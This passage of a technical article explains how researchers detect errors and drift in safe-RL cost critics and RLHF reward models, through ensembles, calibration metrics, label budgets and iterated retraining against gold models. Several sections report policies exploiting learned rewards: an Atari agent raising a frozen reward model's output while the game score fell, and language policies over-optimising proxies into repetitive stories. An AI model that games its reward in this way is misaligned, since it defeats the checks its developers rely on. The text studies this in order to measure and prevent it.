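Another approach is to train several cost critics and combine their estimates. In the example with two actions that each cost 10, averaging two critics with independent errors raises the expected minimum from 9 to 9.25. Using the higher of the two estimates for each action raises it to 10.25, which is slightly pessimistic. With the highest of four, it is about 11.5.

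If the critics make the same errors, none of this helps and the figure stays at 9. Gao and colleagues found that using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimate but didn't eliminate it. They attribute the rest to remaining correlation between the two networks.

Averaging costs little. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports much steadier cost estimates from an averaged ensemble, with only a small increase in computing time. For more protection, Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound:

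cost estimate = average of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If four cost critics predict 20, 22, 26 and 28, the average is 24, which is under a limit of 25. The standard deviation is 3.2, so the upper bound (the average plus k standard deviations) is 25.6 with k at 0.5 and 30.3 with k at 2, both over the limit.

Wu and colleagues first showed that a standard Lagrangian method severely underestimated cost compared with the average over 100 test episodes. Using the bound reversed the underestimation on a hopping robot. Larger values of k generally lowered the real cost, but too large a value also limited the reward. With k at 0, the agent never learned to stay within the limit on two of the navigation tasks.

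The bound is weakest when costs are rare. On one navigation task, it did not overestimate cost early in training, because the data contained too few costs for the critics to learn from. If none of the critics has been trained on an accident, all of them may predict a cost near zero, and their agreement makes the estimate look reliable.

Methods that learn only from recorded data can't test a risky action to learn its cost, so many deliberately raise their cost estimates. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) does this for unsafe actions and for actions unlike those in the data. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper confidence bound and compares its method with several others. Two of those are shown here: BCQ-Lag, which relies on a multiplier, and CPQ, which uses a highly conservative cost critic.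 A reward of 1 matches the best recorded episode and 0 the worst. Costs are in brackets, and a cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Robot | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

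CPQ's caution reduced its reward. On Ant it incurred no cost but got less reward than the worst recorded episode, and on Walker it got a tenth of BCQ-Lag's reward. It still far exceeded the cost limit on HalfCheetah, so a pessimistic critic doesn't guarantee safety. Guo and colleagues' method stayed within the limit on all four robots but lost between 0.06 and 0.20 of BCQ-Lag's reward. It also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the ensemble may not be the only reason it stayed within the limit.

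Caution doesn't always reduce reward. Wu and colleagues tested their full method on an advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers and has to meet each one's target return on investment. In the fourth week, their method brought in payments of 226, compared with 96 for the best competing method, and missed the target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5%. The method also changes the Lagrangian to stabilise training, which probably contributed to these results.

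Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, train critics that predict a range of possible costs and, on some tasks, discard the lowest predictions. They tested driving agents on 2,000 overtaking runs. A standard Lagrangian agent had 194 collisions and 2 timeouts. An agent with the more cautious critics had 97 collisions but 887 timeouts. Their own agent, which combined the same kind of critics with a different way of exploring, had 99 collisions and no timeouts. They trained each agent only once, but the result suggests that much of the cautious agent's lost reward came from how it explored rather than from its cost estimates.

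### Tuning the multiplier

A better-tuned multiplier can reduce violations without changing the critic. In the standard update, the multiplier λ accumulates past violations, so it rises too late and stays high after the cost has fallen. Stooke and colleagues show that this makes costs swing above and below the limit. Slowing the multiplier down is a poor remedy because it can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, even though convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy.

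PID control, a standard engineering technique, adds two terms to the accumulated violation, one for the current violation and one for how fast the cost is rising. These terms damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. But they can't correct the critic's errors about which actions are dangerous, and Gao and colleagues found underestimates with this method too.

### Finding an underestimate

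Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a researcher runs the policy many times from each of 1,000 states to measure their true future costs.

| True cost | States | Average true cost | Average prediction | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 800 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 10 to 20 | 100 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | 60 | 25 | 21 | −4 |
| Over 30 | 40 | 54 | 20 | −34 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.36 | 8.36 | 0 |

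The average error is zero because small overestimates in 800 safe states cancel large underestimates in the 40 most dangerous ones. Breaking down the signed error by cost level reveals these underestimates. The error near the limit, in the third row, is worth plotting separately because an error of 4 there can change whether a state looks safe, while the same error at a true cost of 4 does not.

The missed-violation rate is the share of states with true costs over the limit that the critic estimates to be under it. If 70 of the 1,000 states have true costs above the limit of 25 and the critic estimates 60 of those below 25, the rate is 86%. The false-alarm rate, the share of states under the limit that the critic estimates to be over it, should be reported with it, because a critic that rates every state as dangerous would have a missed-violation rate of zero.

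Some states land in the table's "Over 30" row partly because noise made their measured costs high, so even a perfect critic would seem to underestimate costs there. Using one set of runs to group the states and another to measure the error avoids this bias.

Measuring the risk of rare accidents takes far more runs than measuring the risk of common ones. If 1% of runs from a state end in a collision, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include none. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, a collision cost 10 and the limit was 0.01. Ignoring discounting, that limit allows an average of one collision per 1,000 runs, so 100 runs would be too few to distinguish a policy within the limit from one several times over it.

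The gap between predicted and observed episode cost is easier to track because it compares the critic's value for each starting state with the cost of the episode that followed, which requires no resets. Both figures must use the same discounting. A steady cost of 0.05 per step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted total is about 5 with γ at 0.99, so comparing the two would make an accurate critic's estimate look ten times too low.

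Li and colleagues plotted the error in their critics' cost estimates throughout training on navigation tasks where costs are rare. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents exceeded the cost limit. They conclude that for such tasks the underestimate is a bigger obstacle than the method of exploration. Plotting the error over time also shows whether it is shrinking, as it did for their method, or growing, which means the critic is drifting towards assigning low cost to behaviour it was meant to prevent.

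Observed costs need the same breakdown as errors. In *Saute RL* (2022), a PID Lagrangian agent driving a simulated car to a goal had an average cost of 13.7 per episode during training, lower than CPO's 16.8. But a tenth of its episodes had costs of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had costs of 83 or more. For an agent with no safety limit, one in a hundred had costs of 68 or more. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average costs separately for safe and unsafe runs, and a developer could split the critic's errors in the same way.

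### Pessimism is not drift

A deliberately pessimistic critic will fail a simple test for bias, because its estimates are supposed to be too high. Its estimates can also change a lot while the objective stays the same. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction for a state stays at 24 while the standard deviation falls from 3 to 0.5 as the critics gather data. An upper bound set two standard deviations above the average then falls from 30 to 25. Wu and colleagues observed the bound approach the true cost as the critics came to agree.

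Pessimism can also hide real drift. If the average prediction falls from 24 to 20 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3, the bound stays at 26. A developer should therefore record the average and the spread separately at every checkpoint, along with settings such as k or MICE's β. *BCPPO* (2026) separates them in its training method, using disagreement between cost critics only to penalize uncertain actions and handling predicted and observed average cost separately.

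The average prediction can then go through the same tests as any other critic's. The pessimistic estimate needs a check that it is still at least as high as the costs that occur. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the highest of four critics' predictions so that one low prediction can't make an action look safe. If measured costs in risky states regularly exceed the highest prediction, all four critics are underestimating the danger.

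## Accuracy and calibration against held-out human labels

Developers can check a cost critic against measured costs, but nobody can measure the true score of an email. For this kind of task, they usually check a reward model against held-out human labels, which are people's choices between pairs of answers that weren't used in training. The model can fail this check by giving a higher score to the answer people liked less. It can also fail by ranking the answers correctly but with a score gap that implies much more or less agreement among people than there is.

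### Accuracy, Brier score and calibration error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the answer the person chose higher than the other, by any margin. Random guessing would get about 50%.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability, p, that a person will choose the higher-scoring answer. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match what people do. For example, people should choose the higher-scoring answer in about 80% of the pairs where p is 0.8. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities:

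Brier = average of (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups pairs with similar probabilities into bins and compares each bin's average probability with what people chose:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | share of agreement in bin b − average p in bin b |

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a reward model's scores all double between an early and a late checkpoint, and a developer tests both on the same five pairs.

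| Pair | Did the person choose the higher-scoring answer? | p, early | p, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 | no | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| ECE (one bin) | | 0 | 0.13 |

The order of the answers is the same at both checkpoints, so accuracy stays at 80%. Kendall's tau and the EPIC distance would also stay the same. But the late checkpoint predicts 93% agreement when the actual figure is 80%. Larger scores also weaken the effect of a fixed KL penalty during training.

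A model that gives every pair the same score gap can have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing clear cases from close ones, so it helps to report the Brier score too. Small samples inflate ECE. In a bin of 20 pairs with a true agreement rate of 80%, the observed rate will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average by chance.

### Calibration at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made an early check of this kind at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs with the gap between the two responses' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those also trained on harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied.

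The scores were less reliable at the top of the range. When both answers in a pair scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Even a calibrated model should be less accurate on such pairs, because their scores tend to be similar, so the drop alone doesn't show miscalibration. Stronger evidence of miscalibration came from policies trained to get high scores. A 1-point lead should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, but people's preferences between snapshots of a policy didn't match such predictions.

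Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one of the two. The models gave similar scores early in policy training, but later the model that wasn't used for optimisation scored the policies' answers lower than the other did. They attribute the gap to a lack of reward model training data at high scores.

To address this, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks, and retrained on the old and new data together. The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the original language model, 70% on pairs from a system that picked the best of several answers, and 67% on pairs from the newest policies. All three figures come from the same model, so the 7-point difference can't be drift. They attribute it to better answers being harder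 to tell apart. A developer who tested each checkpoint only on that week's answers could therefore see accuracy fall while the reward model was improving.

### Retraining on new batches

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of this cycle at Meta. Raters made more than 1.4 million comparisons of answers in weekly batches, and the researchers held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. Before each new round of policy training, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Reward models trained on more of the data were generally more accurate, and the improvement hadn't levelled off by the end.

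Raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. The table shows the accuracy of the final helpfulness model on helpfulness test data and of the final safety model on safety test data.

| Strength of preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
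| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs. If half the pairs were in the top row and half in the "negligibly better" row, the helpfulness model would be 67.7% accurate. If only a quarter were in the top row and the rest in the "negligibly better" row, the same model would be 61.2% accurate. Reporting accuracy by strength of preference avoids this problem. The Meta researchers consider the clear pairs the most important for improving the policy.

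*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives figures for a reward model and a cost model over three rounds. The cost model scores how harmful an answer is, with scores above 0 meaning harmful. In each round, the researchers collected answers from the current policy, paid people to label them, and trained both models. They also trained a "unified" pair on balanced data from all three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
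|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by 11 points after the first round, but the data also changed. From the second round on, researchers attacked the policy and added the kinds of prompts that had succeeded, so it is unclear from these figures whether the cost model got worse or the test got harder.

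Testing every round's model on every round's held-out pairs would give a grid of results. Comparing different models on the same pairs would show the effect of the model, and comparing one model's results across sets of pairs would show the effect of the data. Bai and colleagues' figures of 74%, 70% and 67% are one row of such a grid.

Accuracy can also mislead when harmful answers become rare. Raters marked 53.08% of the policy's answers on the evaluation prompts as harmful before training and 2.45% by the end. A cost model that labeled all the final answers safe would be 97.55% accurate but miss every harmful one.

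*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the ranking half of the cost model's training. When two answers are both harmless, the method still forces one to have a higher cost. Six answers to one prompt give 15 comparisons but only 6 safety labels, so the comparisons dominate training. Ranking accuracy could rise because the model had learned distinctions unrelated to danger.

### Newer tests

*RewardBench 2* is a harder public test. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier tests. In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer highest out of four, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth area, "Ties", has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong answers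 than among the right ones.

In 2025, the best trained reward model averaged 76.7% over the six areas. It scored 95.8% on safety but only 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Its accuracy was about 83% if every question outside Ties counts equally. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reported 89.4% on 1,723 of the questions for Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Scores have clearly risen, though the two sets of questions may differ slightly.

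The labels in RewardBench 2 come largely from language-model judges, automatic checkers and majority votes rather than from human preferences, though people verified some of them. Such labels suit questions with a right answer, but they don't show whether a reward model ranks emails the way people would.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. With four answers, the probability that answer i is best is

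p_i = exp(r_i) / ( exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4) )

so scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first answer a 61% chance. Models with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE, but the match wasn't perfect. The link was weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small slip can make a whole answer wrong in those areas, so a model's confidence says less about whether the answer is correct.

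*CHARM* (2025) uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous language models. The votes give each language model an Elo rating, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. *CHARM* scored answers from 24 language models with a Skywork reward model and compared the resulting win rates with those predicted by the Elo ratings. The reward model overvalued some language models' answers. Correcting it with Arena ratings reduced the mismatch, even for language models that weren't used in the correction. Such a bias could look like progress in training if a policy drifted towards the style of an overvalued model.

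In 2025, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* also found a problem at high scores. A preference score between 0 and 1 tracked answers' win rates up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the answers, so this is weaker evidence about human preferences than Bai and colleagues' comparisons.

### Why a fixed test set can miss a failure

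A test set collected at the start of training contains answers from the initial policy, π₁, but later in training the accuracy that matters is accuracy on answers from the current policy, π_i. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this mismatch as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right judgement of each input stays the same.

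Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. The reward model is 80% accurate on 900 pairs of plain answers and 50% accurate on 100 pairs of long, confident ones, for an average of 77%. During training, the policy learns to write long, confident answers, until they make up 60% of its pairs. The reward model's accuracy on the pairs it has to score falls to 62%, but its accuracy on the fixed test set is still 77%.

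Ackermann and colleagues show that extra labels on the initial policy's answers don't solve this. A reward model of limited size can't match human judgement everywhere, so the best fit to π₁'s answers is generally not the best fit to π_i's, even with unlimited data. They illustrate this with a policy that chooses points on a plane and a reward model with four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's choices, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

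Their correction gives each labelled pair of answers, a and b, a weight:

w = π_i(a) π_i(b) / ( π₁(a) π₁(b) )

Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write get more weight. Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain the reward model, but they can also correct a test result. In the example, plain pairs get a weight of 0.44 and confident ones a weight of 6, which brings the estimate to the correct 62%. But the estimate then depends mostly on the 100 confident pairs, so it is only as precise as one from about 265 unweighted pairs.

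Long answers make this worse, because the ratio multiplies over every token. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. In one comparison, the full method raised the policy's win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, measured with a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for people. Changing only the reference policy in the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%, so much of the gain didn't come from the weights. If the test set lacks a kind of answer, no weighting can make up for it, and new labels are needed.

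### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration on the policy's current answers throughout training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. The reward for each answer was the judge's probability that the final result was correct. The judge came from their own company and was based on a 27-billion-parameter model. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze it.

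On the 25,600 answers, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077. A comparison judge, which used the same base model and prompt but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106. The first judge's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to get inflated scores from it.

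The labels were answer keys, not human judgements. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can stay calibrated about whether maths answers are correct while the policy changes. This may be easier than staying calibrated about what people prefer. Each judge scored answers from the policy it was training, so the two error figures cover the same problems but different answers. The researchers ran each version only once.

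ECE isn't enough on its own. In a separate test on a shared set of answers, the two judges had almost identical ECEs of 0.058 and 0.059 after calibration with 100 labels. But their Brier scores were 0.184 and 0.222, because the first judge was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration also failed to carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the initial model mostly got wrong, the judge's average probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge went from slightly underconfident to overconfident even though its weights hadn't changed. A small number of new labels can help. On programming questions, calibrating on 100 labelled answers cut the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

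An ordinary reward model needs calibration before a single score can be read as a probability. Skywork-Reward-V2's uncalibrated scores implied that 90% of a set of answers were correct, when only 47% were. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so training did not fix what a score of 0 should mean.

### How many labels a test needs

Without answer keys, a developer has to pay for labels. The number needed to detect a change in accuracy is roughly

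n = 7.85 × v / d²

where d is the size of the change and v measures how much chance affects the comparison. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. If each checkpoint has its own sample of pairs, v is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.389, and the test needs about 3,400 labels per checkpoint. If both checkpoints score the same pairs, only the pairs where the verdict changes add noise. If 6% of all pairs go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, v is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or 0.089, and about 780 labels are enough. The same 780 labels can be reused for every later checkpoint, while ten separate samples would need 34,000.

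The reduction in labels is smaller if many verdicts change in both directions. If 20% of verdicts went from right to wrong at the later checkpoint and 17% went from wrong to right, detecting the same 3-point fall would take about 3,200 labels. Such changes are more likely when a developer retrains the reward model from scratch than when training continues.

By this formula, comparing two of Meta's batches of 1,000 could reliably detect a fall of about 6 points but not one of 3. In Safe RLHF, the reward model's accuracy fell by 2.4 points between the first two rounds, and confirming a fall that small would take about 4,800 labels per round. Repeated testing also adds false alarms, and a developer who tests 20 checkpoints at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about one.

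Reusing the same pairs saves labels but brings back covariate shift. A developer can avoid this by labelling about 780 pairs of the current policy's answers and scoring them with both the new reward model and a saved copy of the old one. To test the highest-scoring tenth of answers just as precisely, the developer would need about 780 pairs from that tenth alone.

### When the raters disagree or change

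Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can appear. In Safe RLHF, raters agreed with one another 69% of the time about which answer was more helpful. Raters would agree at that rate if they split 81% to 19% on every pair, and the best possible model would then match a single rater's label 81% of the time. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 69%. The true limit lies between these two figures, so the first reward model's 78% accuracy may have been close to the best that the labels allowed.

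The Brier score also depends on how much raters disagree. On pairs where raters split 81 to 19, a perfectly calibrated model would get 0.15, so a higher score may mean only that the new pairs are more contested. In the Llama 2 evaluations, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two language models being compared were closely matched.

Agreement also depends on the question raters answer. In Safe RLHF, agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when raters judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

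Raters also change over time. Bai and colleagues' group of raters changed during their study, and they expect that the group's quality improved. They also found smaller differences between language models than in an earlier study, and suggest that the raters may have changed or become used to better answers. Researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of a sample of pairs, so replacing one group with another could change many labels.

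A change in labeling instructions can look just like drift in the reward model. Suppose a frozen reward model is 80% accurate, and new instructions reverse 10% of the labels, regardless of whether the model was right. Its measured accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%.

To detect a change in the raters or their instructions, a developer can ask the current raters to relabel some old pairs, mixed in with new ones so that the raters can't tell which are which. The frozen model's scores for the old pairs don't change, so if its accuracy on them falls by more than chance would explain, the raters or their instructions must have changed. The developer can also compare the old and new labels directly, but this requires knowing how often raters from the same period disagree. If two raters from the same month disagree on 31% of pairs, only disagreement beyond 31% points to a change over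 time.

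## Training policies on successive versions of a reward model

Held-out labels test a reward model on answers that already exist. Training a policy on the reward model is a harder test, because training pushes the policy toward whatever answers score highest. To measure the effect of this pressure, researchers train a separate policy on each version of the reward model and compare the policies on a fixed reference objective, such as the real score in a game.

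### A frozen reward model in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment mentioned at the start, in which an agent exploited a frozen reward model. They first trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that had access to the real score chose the better clip in place of a person. They trained the agent and the reward model together, so new comparisons covered the agent's latest behaviour.

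The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, although a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's output rose as the game score fell. However, the published curves show only one run per game.

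A frozen reward model does not drift, so comparing it with earlier versions of itself would not have revealed a fault. It can also look accurate on familiar behaviour. In Hero, the learned reward tracked the game score well over long stretches of play by the agent trained alongside it. The labels had probably corrected the loopholes this agent found, but a new agent can find others.

While labelling continued, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the reward model's output rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when they stopped the feedback. In these games, the reward model had to keep changing to stay close to its objective.

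### Gold models and optimisation pressure

Most language tasks have no game score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a frozen "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from the labels, and a policy trains on the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's answers. Because the same model supplies the labels and the final scores, changing raters cannot explain a gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores.

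The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. As a policy trained, its gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The coefficient β controls how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with the policy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly depended on size.

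Suppose α is 1 for two versions of a reward model, and retraining lowers β from 0.3 to 0.25. The formula gives these gold scores:

| KL divergence | Policy trained on old version | Policy trained on new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 106 | 3.1 (peak) | 4.3 |
| 403 | 2.0 | 5.0 (peak) |
| 786 | 0 | 4.7 |

Successive versions of a reward model look almost the same after a little policy training, but the difference becomes large as training continues. Comparing the versions on a fixed set of answers cannot show this, because the difference depends on how hard the policy has optimised against each version.

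Gao and colleagues used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model several times during training. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the predicted gold score by β d log k. With β at 0.3 and d at 10, the second round adds 2.1 and the fourth adds 0.9. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

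### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but in this experiment a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and a new proxy learned from the choices. A policy then trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the proxy and the gold model both scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

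Every new proxy started from the same base model. The researchers varied what else passed from one round to the next.

| Part of the system | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | Newest only, all so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round | All so far |
| Reward | Newest proxy, mean or minimum of all proxies' scores, or one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter proxies |
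| Starting policy | Original policy, last round's final policy, or a blend of last round's starting and final policies | Original policy |

When the researchers kept all the labels and reset the policy each round, the proxy's scores moved closer to the gold scores in every round. The policy's gold score at a given KL divergence also rose, but levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero whichever way the researchers combined the labels.

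More data explains only part of this. A proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs in round four had no more labels than the first proxy, but the policy trained against it held up much better. This is probably because the newest pairs came from a policy already trained on earlier proxies, so they covered the kinds of answer that those proxies had overrated.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data quantity separately, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and answers from one fixed policy. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to pick the answer it scored highest out of up to 8,192 (best-of-n sampling). The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), as in their theory,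 going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises it by only about 10%.

Over-optimised policies recovered poorly. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

A policy that carries over bad behaviour from an earlier round can get a low gold score even if the new reward model is sound. A developer measuring drift should therefore start every policy from the same checkpoint to compare versions of the reward model fairly.

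### Maximum mean discrepancy

Average scores can hide a mismatch among the highest-scoring answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. They first standardised each set of scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a difference in scale or a constant offset would not count. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

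MMD² = E[ k(p, p′) ] + E[ k(g, g′) ] − 2 E[ k(p, g) ]

Here p and p′ are two proxy scores drawn at random, and g and g′ are two gold scores. The function k measures how close two scores are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2), which is 1 when a and b are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, a proxy score is on average as close to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the MMD is 0.

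In every round, the MMD fell early in policy training and rose again at high KL divergence. The rise was fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore made the proxies more robust, but a policy that moved far enough from its starting point still produced answers that the latest proxy scored differently from the gold model.

The MMD has a serious weakness because it never compares the two models' scores for the same answer. Suppose the gold model scores three answers 1, 2 and 4. A proxy that scores them 1, 4 and 2 has the same distribution of scores, so the MMD is 0, even though the proxy ranks the wrong answer first. A proxy that scores them 1, 3 and 4 gets the order right, but its MMD² is about 0.05. The MMD should therefore be used with a measure that compares scores answer by answer, such as Kendall's tau.

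### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

A reward model can also become more accurate but less useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that read two short stories and name the better one. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled the training data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

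The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at seven points in its training and trained a policy on each version. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories.

| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Policies trained with the judge from step 250 scored higher on the gold model than those trained with the more accurate judge from step 300. The judge's training method was effective by the usual standard of accuracy. In a separate comparison of methods, it raised a judge of this size from 60.0% to 83.2%, while the next best method reached 64.7%. Raychev and colleagues do not report repeated runs for each checkpoint, so chance could explain the order of two neighbouring checkpoints.

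A larger set of comparisons supports the same conclusion. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave the verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, so those policies would win about 67% of comparisons.

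Between steps 320 and 460, one policy trained on a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 in that judge's ratings but fell from 803 to 502 in the gold model's. Judged by the gold model, the later policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one.

The result also depends on the training step chosen for the comparison. A policy trained on the same reasoning judge before fine-tuning peaked at 542, far below the 803 reached with the fine-tuned judge. But it peaked at step 460, when the fine-tuned judge's policy had fallen to 502. A comparison at that step alone would suggest that fine-tuning had made the judge slightly worse, although ten steps earlier the fine-tuned judge's policy had led by 577 to 414.

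The researchers caution that their gold model also gives immediate verdicts and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may share the immediate judges' biases. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, the immediate judges' policies won 42, too close to half to settle the question. They add that the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

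People also did not rate the policies' stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained on an immediate judge began with the same line. The gold model rated that policy highly, but a reader who saw several of its stories might not.

### Why accuracy is not enough

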